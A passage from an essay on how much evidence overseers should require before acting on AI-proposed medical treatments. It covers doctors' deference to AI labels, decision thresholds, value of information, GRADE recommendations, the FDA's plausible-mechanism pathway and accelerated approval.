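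The AI's classification was meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Drug that works: "highly sensitive" | Drug that works: "less sensitive" | Useless drug: "highly sensitive" | Useless drug: "less sensitive" |
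|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In both experiments, doctors treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the drug worked better in them. They also gave the useless drug almost the same ratings as the one that worked. Different doctors took part in the two experiments, so the comparison is not exact, but doctors seem to have paid very little attention to how patients did without the drug.

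The way doctors chose whom to treat made this mistake easier. In the second experiment, the average doctor gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover, which looks like success. Of the roughly 7 patients in that group who went without the drug, about 5 recovered. That is about the same rate, but it is hard to notice with so few untreated patients. The "less sensitive" group allowed a much better comparison, with about 11 treated patients and 19 untreated ones, but doctors still rated the drug at 47 there.

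The design shows that the labels influenced the doctors, since each doctor saw patients with each label and the patients otherwise had the same chances. But every doctor was told that the labels came from an AI, so it's unclear whether labels from a colleague or a blood test would have had the same effect. An earlier study by the same researchers suggests that they might. Its participants, who were members of the public, made the same mistakes even though the study didn't explicitly attribute the classification to an AI.

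The second experiment also cannot show that the AI caused the belief in a useless drug, because it had no group without labels, and people often believe in useless treatments for conditions from which most patients recover anyway. The AI gave no explanation for its classification, so the experiments did not test whether a convincing mechanism would have made the doctors learn even more slowly.

Vinas and colleagues point out that doctors who know nothing about a disease may reasonably defer to a classification system, particularly if they assume somebody has tested it. That could justify how the participants treated the first few patients. It is a weaker reason for rating a drug 68 out of 100 after 60 patients, when treated patients had recovered no more often than untreated ones. Real doctors would usually have more information, but they would see patients over months rather than minutes,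 and would seldom learn what happened to everyone they left untreated.

These results are a good reason not to rely on informal experience to correct premature adoption. If a doctor gives an unproven drug to the patients an AI recommends and most of them get better, the doctor will probably conclude that the drug works. This may also help explain why some practices continue for years after a trial contradicts them.

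### From one decision to adoption

None of these experiments directly tests whether explanations cause premature adoption. Most of them measure single judgements, and the medical ones are mainly about diagnosis or choosing an established drug. The researchers could score each response against a known right answer. Vinas and colleagues did use an unproven treatment, but their experiment didn't include an explanation.

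Adopting an untested treatment is a different sort of decision. It usually involves several people, takes months and costs money, and any of these might make an explanation less influential. A committee has time to consult a sceptical specialist. It can also ask for a trial first, which the medical students couldn't do. But one persuasive document may influence a whole committee, and people who have publicly approved a treatment may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

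Research ideas are somewhat closer to untested treatments, because nobody knows yet whether they are right. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each hypothesis was, and how willing they would be to adopt it.

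Scientists' willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended most on how probable it seemed, which had more than twice the weight of novelty or feasibility. Scientists in medicine were the most willing to adopt AI ideas. They and the biologists also gave extra weight to probability, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the high cost of failed experiments in those fields.

These results suggest how a persuasive explanation could lead to earlier adoption. The medical students' experiment shows that explanations can raise the probability people give to an AI's suggestion, and the scientists' ratings show that people prefer to adopt ideas they consider probable. But nobody in the survey was deciding whether to treat a patient, and its researchers did not vary the explanations, so the connection between the two results is only an inference.

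Scientists also gave higher probabilities to AI hypotheses that resembled their own. A proposal that an AI builds from an overseer's published work may therefore seem more convincing to that overseer than it should. Every model in the study was also less likely than the human scientists to propose that something has no effect. Overseers most need to consider that hypothesis, because many plausible treatments have no effect.

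Testing directly whether explanations cause premature adoption would not be very difficult. Researchers could collect proposals for treatments whose trials have finished but whose results are not yet public, and give them to real funding or hospital committees. Half of the committees, chosen at random, would also see an AI's account of the mechanism. Each committee would decide whether to reject each treatment, test it or start using it, and the trial results would later show which decisions were mistakes.

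## How much evidence should be required before acting?

An overseer can reject an AI's proposal, test it or start using it. If testing is impossible, a short calculation can settle whether to reject the proposal or use it.

### The action threshold

Doctors face a similar choice whenever a diagnosis is uncertain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that they may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria isn't very probable, because the disease can kill quickly. But they want to be almost certain that a suspicious patch in the lung is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

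*The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's standard method for calculating such a threshold. The method finds the probability at which treating and not treating have the same expected result. In their version, the doctor doesn't know whether the patient has the disease, but the same algebra applies when an overseer doesn't know whether an AI's proposed treatment works.

Let *p* be the probability that the treatment works, *B* the benefit if it does, and *H* the loss if it doesn't. The expected gain from acting is

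*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

Acting is better than doing nothing if this is above zero, which means

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If a patient would gain 10 months of healthy life when an intervention succeeds and lose 5 months when it fails, the threshold for acting is a success probability of 5/15, or one third. At that probability, the patient gains 10 months one time in three and loses 5 months two times in three, so the expected gain equals the expected loss.

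*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the same threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), so only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. This helps because overseers seldom know either figure well. If they can say only that the harm would be between a quarter of the benefit and equal to it, the threshold is between 20% and 50%, and a proposal with a 10% chance of working falls below that range.

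A mechanism usually predicts the direction of a benefit but not its size, and the size strongly affects the threshold for acting. If the treatment works but adds 1 month instead of 10, the threshold rises from 33% to 83%.

Both figures also depend on the patient's alternatives. Suppose an existing drug already provides 6 months. A patient who takes the new drug instead gains only 4 more months if it works, but loses 11 if it fails (the 6 months they gave up plus the 5 months of harm). The threshold becomes 11/15, or 73%. A lack of alternatives is therefore a good reason to accept weaker evidence.

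### What an explanation is worth

The other half of the calculation is *p*. A reasonable starting point is 10%, roughly the share of drugs entering human trials that are eventually approved. The overseer then adjusts this base rate for what is known about the proposal.

The size of the adjustment depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the treatment works than if it does not. A 10% chance of working is odds of 1 to 9. If an AI could write an explanation this convincing for 80% of the treatments that work and 40% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

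A trial works the same way. One with 90% power gives a positive result for 90% of the treatments that work. If it also gives a positive result for 5% of those that don't work, the ratio is 90/5, or 18.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation the AI could write equally well for a useless treatment | 1 | 10% |
| Somewhat informative explanation | 2 | 18% |
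| Very informative explanation | 5 | 36% |
| Positive trial | 18 | 67% |
| Two independent positive trials | 324 | 97% |
| Negative trial | 0.1 | 1% |

If an intervention has a 10% chance of working and the threshold for acting is one third, an explanation would need a ratio above 4.5 to justify acting. Even genetic support, which is among the best evidence for a mechanism that researchers can get before a trial, falls short of that. The success rates given earlier for drugs with and without it imply a ratio of only about 2.7, which would raise the 10% chance to about 23%.

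Overseers can also easily count an explanation twice. Nearly every drug that enters a human trial has a plausible mechanism, so the 10% starting probability already accounts for one, and only an unusually good explanation should raise it. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several explanations also double-counts evidence if they all rely on one theory of the disease. Two ratios of 5 would raise the probability from 10% to 74% only if the explanations were independent.

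Trials can be overrated too. The ratio of 18 assumes that a useless treatment looks good only 5% of the time. If poor methods raise that to 20%, a positive result has a ratio of only 4.5 and raises a 10% probability that the treatment works to one third. But regulators usually allow only a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will look beneficial. A positive result from a good trial at that standard has a ratio of 36 and would raise the same 10% to 80%.

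### Testing first

When an intervention can be tested, meeting the threshold for action is not enough to justify acting immediately, because the overseer can avoid many mistakes by waiting for the result.

Consider a disease with 10,000 new patients a year, and a treatment that doctors would use for ten years. As before, each patient gains 10 months of healthy life if the treatment works and loses 5 if it fails. A trial with the accuracy described above would take three years. Nobody outside the trial would get the treatment during that time, and afterwards doctors would use it only if the result was positive. The table gives the expected total in months of healthy life, leaving out the cost of the trial and the effects on its participants.

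| Chance that the treatment works | Use it now | Test it first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −350,000 | +47,000 |
| 18% | −227,000 | +100,000 |
| 36% | +36,000 | +214,000 |
| 67% | +500,000 | +414,000 |

With a 36% chance of working, the treatment passes the one-third threshold, so using it now is slightly better than rejecting it. But testing it first is about six times as good as using it now, even though 30,000 patients go without it during the test. Using it now is the best choice only if its chance of working is above 57%, compared with 33% if testing weren't an option.

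Economists call the improvement from deciding after a test instead of before it the value of information. It tends to be largest when the decision is close, because a result is then most likely to change the decision. By 67%, most positive results would only confirm what the overseer already planned to do, and the loss from delay exceeds the value of the information.

If doctors used the treatment while testing it and stopped promptly after a negative result, early use at 36% would add about 11,000 months to the 214,000. At 18%, it would lose 68,000 months. So if early use really didn't interfere with learning whether the treatment works, the simple threshold of one third would be right for those three years.

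Early use of a treatment usually interferes with testing it. Patients who can get the treatment from their own doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they may not receive it. Doctors may also keep using it after a negative result, as happened with heart stents and the brain monitors used in surgery. Gershengorn (2020), in *Early adoption of critical care interventions is unjustifiable without concomitant effectiveness study*, accepts that some intensive care doctors will always be eager to adopt new treatments, but would allow them to do so early only if they study the effects at the same time. This is a sensible compromise, but unless they choose at random which patients get the treatment, the comparison will have the same weakness as the early studies of hormone therapy.

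Reversibility matters for the patient as well, because people can stop taking a tablet the day a trial fails, but a surgeon can't put back an organ. Withdrawing a treatment also costs money. When evidence is insufficient, the US Preventive Services Task Force considers the burden of the disease, the potential harm, the cost and current practice. According to *An interpretive review of consensus statements on clinical guideline development*, that cost includes the cost of withdrawing an intervention that turned out not to work.

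The value of a trial also grows with the number of people who will use its result, while the participants' losses stay much the same. Suppose 500 people receive the treatment in a trial when its chance of working is 18%, and each loses 2.3 months on average. A later patient gains about 1.4 months from the trial, so at least 800 later patients are needed to make up for the participants' losses. A common disease will have that many new patients within weeks, but a very rare one might never have enough.

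When an illness is severe, a doctor and a regulator can disagree about how much evidence to require without either being mistaken. A patient who will die within six months can't benefit from the results of a three-year trial, so the doctor can reasonably apply the simple threshold, which may be very low for someone with so little to lose. The regulator has to consider everyone who will get the disease over the next decade, and the trial may be worth far more to them than early access. If the regulator lets every doctor act on the simple threshold, the trial may never happen.

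### The cost of being wrong

All of this assumes that the amount of evidence needed depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. Some philosophers of science resisted that idea because it seems to let values into science.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis needs to be must depend on "how serious a mistake would be". No evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. People should want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison, but they can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

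One objection is that scientists can avoid the problem by reporting a probability and letting other people decide what to do. Rudner replied that someone who reports 70% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, and so has made the same kind of judgement. This reply isn't fully convincing, since people can state a rough estimate without accepting it the way they accept a drug as safe. The calculations above take the objector's approach by keeping *p* separate from *B* and *H*.

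Heather Douglas gives a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists make many choices before they reach a conclusion, including which method to use, which data to trust and how to interpret them. Any of these choices can be wrong, and whoever receives the final probability usually can't see them. Douglas takes the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel and uses it to mean the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She thinks this risk is present at each of these stages.

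Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals that receive no dioxin also get cancer, so researchers have to decide how big a difference between the groups counts as real. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better or larger experiment can reduce both errors. Many researchers use whatever standard is traditional in their field or comes with their software, without thinking about how it balances the two errors.

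An overseer who reads an AI's proposal is in the position Douglas describes. The AI has already selected which papers to rely on and which contrary results to leave out, and its estimate of *p* depends on those choices. If they make *p* too high, the overseer can set *B* and *H* carefully and still get a bad answer.

### Is the bar too low or too high?

Prasad and Cifu, whose work on medical reversal supplied much of the evidence on failed practices, think medicine requires too little proof. According to UChicago Medicine, they argue in their book that approval "often sets the bar too low" and that developers should have to show that a treatment clearly works before doctors adopt it widely. They worry about the patients who are put at risk or harmed, and also that each reversal makes people trust medicine less. Cifu complains that treatments often begin with "only a good story", often from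 someone who stands to profit.

The evidence for screening tests ought to be especially strong, because people take them while they are still well. A useless screening test can turn millions of healthy people into patients, and each of them has a small chance of benefiting and a great deal to lose.

Requiring more evidence before acting can cause harm. *Thresholds for statistical and clinical significance in systematic reviews with meta-analytic methods* recommends a strict eight-step procedure for judging treatments, and acknowledges that it may delay effective ones and leave some patients without any evidence-based treatment. The paper still calls the procedure more ethically defensible than using treatments on weak evidence. That may often be true, but it can't be true for every disease, because the harm from delay varies so much.

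Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, tried to calculate the false positive rate that would do the least total harm for each disease, counting both useless drugs that pass and good drugs that fail. The usual rate is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has no good treatment, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the usual standard is too strict. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard is slightly too lax.

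Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier working paper with the same title. They score the severity of each disease from 0 to 1 by adding its yearly deaths to the years people live with disability because of it, then dividing by the number of people who have it or died of it. They use this score as the harm, per patient, of rejecting a drug that works. They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 for every disease, an estimate based on the harm that medical treatment does in general. They also count the harm to people who take a useless drug in the trial and the harm of making everyone wait for a good one.

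| Disease | Severity | Best false positive rate | People in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Even for pancreatic cancer, the method recommends a randomised trial with more than 2,000 people. It lowers the standard a drug has to meet in that trial, but does not support skipping the trial for a drug with a good mechanism. The same is true of cirrhosis, the advanced scarring that a drug like vorinostat would need to prevent.

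The high rate for pancreatic cancer also depends on two generous assumptions. One is that a drug has a 50% chance of working before the trial starts. This is reasonable for a drug that has done well in Phase 2, since about 55% of drugs pass Phase 3, but far too optimistic for a drug with only a plausible mechanism. If the chance is 10%, the working paper's formula gives a best rate of about 4% for pancreatic cancer, not far from the usual 2.5%. If regulators kept the 27.9% rate for such drugs, about 72% of the ones that passed would be useless.

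The other assumption is that a good drug would be a cure, so rejecting it leaves the patient with a burden the drug would have removed entirely. Few cancer drugs come close to curing the disease. If a successful drug removed a fifth of the burden, the best rate for pancreatic cancer would fall from 28% to about 6%, even if the chance of a drug succeeding were 50%.

These problems don't undermine the main idea that one standard can't suit every disease. The dispute is also smaller than it seems. Many of the reversals that worry Prasad and Cifu involve common conditions that patients live with for years, and for several of these, such as diabetes, Montazerhodjat and Lo also find the usual standard too lax. They disagree mainly about deadly diseases with no good treatment, where a lower standard seems right for a drug that has already shown some benefit in patients.

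Another complaint is that the rules ignore useful evidence. Bagshaw and Bellomo (2008), in *The need to reform our assessment of evidence from clinical trials*, say that systems for grading evidence put too much weight on randomised trials and should also consider biological plausibility and whether other studies reproduce an effect. They quote the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who said that incomplete knowledge doesn't entitle anyone "to postpone the action that it appears to demand". They are right in principle to count plausibility, since leaving out evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 makes an estimate worse. But they also want researchers to test any new grading system empirically. Without such a test, a committee would have to guess how much weight to give a good mechanism, and the experiments on explanations suggest that it would often give it too much.

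### What guideline makers do

People who write medical guidelines have to give advice even when the evidence is poor. Most use the GRADE system, which rates recommendations as well as evidence. It separates strong recommendations, which almost every informed patient would want to follow, from weak or "conditional" ones, which many would reasonably turn down.

Weak evidence should normally lead to a weak recommendation. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that someone unsure about the benefits and harms can hardly be confident that one outweighs the other. The current version of the rule, in *Core GRADE 7*, allows exceptions only in special circumstances.

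GRADE lists five of these, and describes them as cases in which a panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment may save lives in an emergency | Vitamin K for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding in the brain | Use it |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm or cost is well established | Whole-body scans to look for cancer | Don't use it |
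| Two treatments may work equally well, and one is clearly safer | Antibiotics instead of radiation or surgery for an early stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria | Use the safer one |
| Two treatments work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Certain blood pressure drugs in pregnancy | Avoid the riskier one |
| A treatment has a modest benefit and may do catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Don't use it |

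Most of the exceptions that allow strong recommendations on weak evidence are reasons for caution. Only the emergency exception allows a panel to strongly recommend a treatment because it might help, and even then the panel needs some evidence of benefit. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* gives the example of oseltamivir, an antiviral drug. The World Health Organization strongly recommended it for avian influenza because the disease kills many of the people who catch it and there was no effective alternative. The evidence was weak because it came from patients with seasonal flu, but they had taken the same drug for a closely related infection. A new AI proposal usually has no comparable evidence.

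Guideline writers often depart from the rule. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined 202 recommendations in eight Irish national guidelines and found that 64% of the strong ones rested on low or very low certainty evidence. Most of these would fit one of the five situations, but the writers didn't say so in any of the guidelines. They may have had good reasons that they didn't record. The five situations may also be so broad that a reader could afterwards fit almost any recommendation into one. An overseer who wants to use an exception should therefore name it before deciding.

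When a treatment is promising but has too little evidence, GRADE also lets a panel recommend it only in research. Panels worry that a favourable recommendation will spread a useless treatment and make it hard to recruit people for trials already under way, and that an unfavourable one will discourage research on it. A research-only recommendation avoids both problems, and a panel can combine it with a strong recommendation against using the treatment outside research.

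GRADE sets three conditions for this. The evidence must be too weak to support a decision either way, more research must be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially, and that research must be worth its cost. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* describes the last condition much like value of information, asking whether the benefit of reducing the uncertainty outweighs the harm and cost of using, or not using, the treatment on present evidence. The panel should also specify which questions the research must answer and which outcomes it should measure, which would stop a company from meeting the condition with another trial of a surrogate.

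This option suits most AI proposals whose only support is a good mechanism, but the condition about cost will exclude many of them. AI systems can propose treatments much faster than trials can recruit patients, and there are not nearly enough patients or money to test them all. A proposal that would merit a trial if considered alone may therefore go untested because testing another has a larger value of information.

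### Should AI face a different bar?

The best argument for treating AI and human proposals alike is that the threshold for acting depends only on what happens to patients. A drug that prevents one stroke in five does so whoever proposed it, and if an overseer withholds it because they distrust the source, some patients will have strokes it would have prevented. Human proposals have problems too, such as proposers who own shares in the company that makes the drug. An AI owns no shares, although the people who run it may.

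The best opposing argument starts with Douglas's point that a scientist's mistake can do more damage than someone else's because people treat what scientists say as authoritative. If thousands of doctors consult the same AI system, they may all receive the same wrong advice in the same month. A thousand human advisers would make different mistakes, and their disagreements would warn people of the uncertainty.

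The argument about shared mistakes is good, but it supports more testing, not a higher threshold for acting. Testing is more valuable for a proposal that will reach a million patients than for one that will reach a hundred, whether the proposal comes from an AI or a famous professor.

The threshold should be the same whether a specialist or an AI system proposes the treatment, but the amount of evidence needed to reach it can differ. Suppose 10% of the treatments a specialist proposes work, but only 2% of those proposed by an AI system that has searched far more widely do. A positive trial with a likelihood ratio of 18 would raise the probability that the specialist's treatment works to 67%, well above a threshold of one third. The same result would raise the probability for the AI's treatment to only 27%, so that treatment would need a second trial or other good evidence.

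The 2% is invented. Nobody knows the real figure for current systems, and it might be higher than the figure for human specialists. Drugs discovered with AI's help have so far passed Phase 2 about as often as other drugs, so their record gives no reason to treat them differently once they reach that phase. The case for extra caution applies mainly to proposals that nobody has tested yet, and it should weaken or disappear for any system whose earlier proposals have worked as often as a good scientist's.

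## When are treatments used on a mechanism without trials?

Patients already receive many treatments that no randomised trial has tested for their condition. Regulators have occasionally approved such treatments on other evidence. Far more often, a doctor prescribes an old drug for a new purpose, which doesn't require the FDA's permission in the United States. Most AI proposals for new uses of old drugs could reach patients through this kind of prescribing, but regulatory approval has had more attention lately because in 2025 the FDA's leaders called one route to approval the "plausible mechanism" pathway.

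### A gene edit for one baby

In *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (2025), Prasad and Makary proposed a route to approval for treatments so individualised that a randomised trial isn't feasible. Their model case was a baby known as K.J., who had carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1 (CPS1) deficiency (AABB, *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies*, 2025). The body makes ammonia when it breaks down protein, and the liver needs the CPS1 enzyme to turn that ammonia into harmless urea. Without the enzyme, ammonia builds up and damages the brain.

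K.J.'s doctors in Philadelphia had a gene editor made to correct one of his two faulty copies of the CPS1 gene, and gave him three doses between February and April 2025. The FDA allowed this under its rules for treating a single patient with an experimental drug.

In February 2026 the FDA turned the proposal into draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists five things a sponsor (the company or laboratory seeking approval) has to show. The table compares them with K.J.'s case, using details his doctors published in the New England Journal of Medicine in May 2025.

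| What the sponsor has to show | K.J.'s case |
|---|---|
| A specific abnormality that clearly causes the disease | Faults in both copies of the CPS1 gene |
| A treatment aimed at that abnormality or close to it | An editor that corrects one wrong letter of DNA in liver cells |
| A well-understood course of the disease without treatment | About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy |
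| Confirmation that the treatment hit its target | Edits in cells and mice, but no sample from K.J.'s own liver, because taking one was too risky |
| Improvement in the patient's condition | He could eat more protein on half the dose of his ammonia-lowering medicine |

This mechanism is far better supported than most. The theory behind the heart rhythm drugs relied on a correlation between extra beats and death, whereas a missing CPS1 enzyme is known to cause this disease. There is also good evidence that a partial repair should help, because K.J.'s parents each carry one faulty and one working copy of the gene, and such carriers are normally healthy. The edit acts on the faulty gene itself, and doctors can follow its effect by measuring ammonia and watching how much protein the child tolerates.

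Even so, K.J.'s doctors couldn't predict from the mechanism how many liver cells the editor would reach, how long the effect would last or whether it would also change DNA elsewhere. He still needed medicine after the treatment. The published report covers only a few weeks after his first doses, and treating one child is unlikely to reveal a harm that affects one patient in fifty.

### What the framework changes

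The draft changes how a sponsor may meet the legal standard of effectiveness, but the standard is the same as before, and a good explanation alone does not meet it. The law requires "substantial evidence", which means at least one adequate and well-controlled clinical study plus confirmatory evidence. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FDA expects the first study in humans to be the main evidence for approval, and may accept a comparison of patients' condition before and after treatment if doctors know how the disease progresses untreated.

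This makes the third requirement in the table very important. Suppose a treatment would help 80% of patients if it works, and the first four patients all improve. If only one untreated patient in ten improves, a useless treatment would produce that result once in 10,000 tries. An overseer who had given the treatment a 10% chance of working could then be almost certain that it works. If half of untreated patients improve, a useless treatment would produce the same result once in 16 tries, and the overseer's estimate should rise only from 10% to about 42%.

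Both calculations assume that the untreated patients were otherwise like the treated ones, an assumption that failed in the early studies of hormone therapy. It can also fail when the untreated patients come from older records, if ordinary care has improved since then. Under the draft, sponsors should therefore start observing patients before treatment and show that neither another treatment nor natural variation could reasonably explain the improvement.

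The draft focuses on genome editing and RNA-based therapies, such as short strands of genetic material that change how a cell reads a faulty gene. It prioritizes rare diseases that are life-threatening or severely debilitating. The FDA may also include other tailored treatments if they directly address the specific cause of the disease.

Vorinostat for liver scarring would be a poor fit because scarring has many causes, the drug affects the activity of many genes, and there are plenty of patients for a randomised trial. A gene edit that an AI system designed for a child like K.J. might qualify, but the sponsor would still have to show that the child got better.

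A mechanism can replace outcome evidence in one case. Once the FDA has approved an edit for some mutations in a gene, the sponsor may be able to add versions for other mutations in the same gene that no study participant had. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) quotes Prasad and Makary's example of a disease with 150 mutations that might need 150 different therapies. Running 150 trials would be impossible, and the products would be mostly identical.

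This resembles the FDA's decision to extend ivacaftor to patients with similar cystic fibrosis mutations, and it seems reasonable for predicting benefits. It is less safe for predicting harms, because each version guides the editor with a different sequence, which could cause edits at a different unintended place in the DNA.

Products that share parts can also share a danger. BioSpace reports that in June 2025 the FDA gave a virus that Sarepta Therapeutics uses to deliver its gene therapies a special status, which let the company reuse data about the virus in later applications. The FDA revoked the status within weeks, citing three deaths linked to the technology. That programme was separate and used a different technology, but the same thing could happen to a family of gene edits.

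The FDA had apparently not finalised the guidance by the end of October 2026, when a Michigan industry group still called it a draft in *FDA's Rare Disease Framework*. By then the agency had also begun a broader review of how it assesses treatments for rare diseases, with comments due on 11 December. The draft doesn't bind the FDA or companies.

### Criticisms and replies

Rare disease advocates welcomed the original proposal, while others called it vague, according to BioCentury's *Makary’s plausible mechanism pathway praised as positive step, criticized for vagueness* (2025). The draft addressed some of this criticism by explaining how the framework fits existing law. Ropes & Gray still questions how much of the framework is new, because the draft often refers to older guidance and the FDA could already approve a rare disease drug on a single study.

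Companies also worry that the FDA won't be as flexible as it promises. In the year before the draft appeared, the agency turned down several rare-disease treatments that relied on comparisons with patients outside the study, and asked for randomised trials instead. Ropes & Gray see a tension between those decisions and the new policy. The two could be consistent if the rejected treatments had weaker mechanisms or were for less predictable diseases, but a company planning a study can't easily tell whether the FDA will ask it for a randomised trial.

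The opposite worry, that the framework will spread to diseases where trials are feasible, seems more serious. Ropes & Gray (2025) report that the pathway in the original article was also open to common diseases, particularly those without a proven treatment. When the FDA presented the draft, Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of its drug centre, said the framework "could really apply to any diseases, even common", if they met the criteria.

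The best reply is that few common diseases would meet the requirements. Most have several causes and a variable course, so a sponsor would struggle to meet the first and third. But a company with a disappointing drug has a strong incentive to argue that its disease is an exception, and the phrase "plausible mechanism" makes that argument sound easier to make than it should be.

Studies after approval are supposed to reveal what a small first study misses. Sponsors will probably have to keep collecting data on safety, and on benefit if the effect might fade. Arnold & Porter note that the draft gives few details about this requirement, and suggest that companies ask how the FDA will enforce it. A permanent edit can't be undone, so if later data show harm, monitoring can only help doctors manage it in patients already treated.

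### Two sides of Vinay Prasad

Vinay Prasad, the oncologist who co-wrote the proposal, also led *A decade of reversal* and, with Adam Cifu, argued that medicine adopts treatments on too little proof. At the time of the proposal, he ran the FDA centre that regulates vaccines and gene therapies, and Martin Makary was the agency's commissioner. Both have since left those posts. *FDA gains ‘continuity’ as Mikhail, Davis named permanent CBER, CDER leaders* (Jensen, 2026) reports a new permanent head for Prasad's old centre, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports the latest temporary replacement for Makary.

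Prasad's two positions conflict less than they seem to. The reversal reviews covered practices that researchers could test in randomised trials and eventually did. The framework is meant for diseases with too few patients for such a trial, so the realistic alternative is a small study or nothing. The framework also requires evidence that patients improve, and his main complaint about many of the reversed practices was that they lacked it.

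In a second article, from February 2026, Makary and Prasad announced that the FDA would normally ask for one good trial with confirmatory evidence, instead of the two trials it had usually expected. But Arnold & Porter report that the FDA could still ask for two if a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action" or if the trial measures a surrogate. A precise mechanism would thus reduce the number of trials from two to one, but would not remove the need for a trial.

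How much the second trial adds depends on how likely the drug was to work before the first. If a drug has a 55% chance of working after Phase 2, one positive trial at the usual standard raises that to about 98%, and a second can't add much. If the chance is only 10%, one positive trial raises it to 80%, so one in five such drugs approved would not work. The new default is therefore riskier for drugs that skip a proper Phase 2.

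The remark about common diseases is much harder to reconcile with the reversal reviews. Many of the failed practices treated common conditions, had a mechanism that experts found convincing, and addressed a need that seemed urgent. Prasad's earlier work is among the best arguments for keeping the framework narrow.

### Approval on a surrogate

In 1992, the FDA created a formal way to approve drugs before knowing whether they help patients, because the AIDS epidemic had made waiting for survival data seem intolerable. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails.

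In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years after each received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. For 20 of them (43%), a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. But the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, often because the drug delayed tumour growth, which is another surrogate. Companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still unresolved.

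Some of the other 57% may still be useful. Some trials were unfinished, and a trial can miss a survival benefit if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse. But all these drugs had already shown an effect in patients, usually by shrinking tumours. A proposal with only a mechanism has less evidence, so an overseer has no reason to give it more than a 43% chance of success.

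Bevacizumab blocks a signal that tumours use to grow new blood vessels. In an early trial in advanced breast cancer, adding it to chemotherapy did not meaningfully delay the cancer's growth. In a second trial, with a different chemotherapy drug, the delay was more than five months, and the FDA gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for this use in 2008 based on that trial. In later trials, the delay was shorter and patients given the drug did not live longer. The FDA revoked the approval in 2011, citing serious side effects such as bleeding.

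Two drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy are a more relevant cautionary case for the plausible mechanism framework. Boys with this disease lack the muscle protein dystrophin because of a fault in one gene. Golodirsen and casimersen are RNA-based drugs that help cells skip the faulty part and make a shortened version of the protein. The cause is known, the drugs act almost directly on it, and muscle samples confirmed that dystrophin rose. The FDA gave golodirsen accelerated approval on that basis in 2019, and casimersen in 2021.

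In 2025 their confirmatory trial found no statistically significant benefit on its main measure, how fast boys could climb four steps. Sarepta, which makes both drugs, partly blamed disruption from the COVID-19 pandemic, and the result doesn't prove that the drugs do nothing. But golodirsen had raised dystrophin only from about 0.1% of the normal level to about 1%. The mechanism was probably right but the effect too small. A sponsor with data like these could satisfy the framework's first four requirements, so the framework has to rely mostly on the fifth, that patients improve.

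### Prescribing an old drug for a new use

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but American doctors can legally prescribe it for others, a practice called off-label prescribing. No regulator has to review the evidence for the other use first, though the manufacturer generally can't advertise that use and an insurer may refuse to pay for it.

Off-label prescribing is common and often sensible. Children, pregnant women and people with rare cancers would have few treatments without it, since companies rarely seek approval for those groups. But the evidence for it is often poor. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in 2001 was off-label, and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support.

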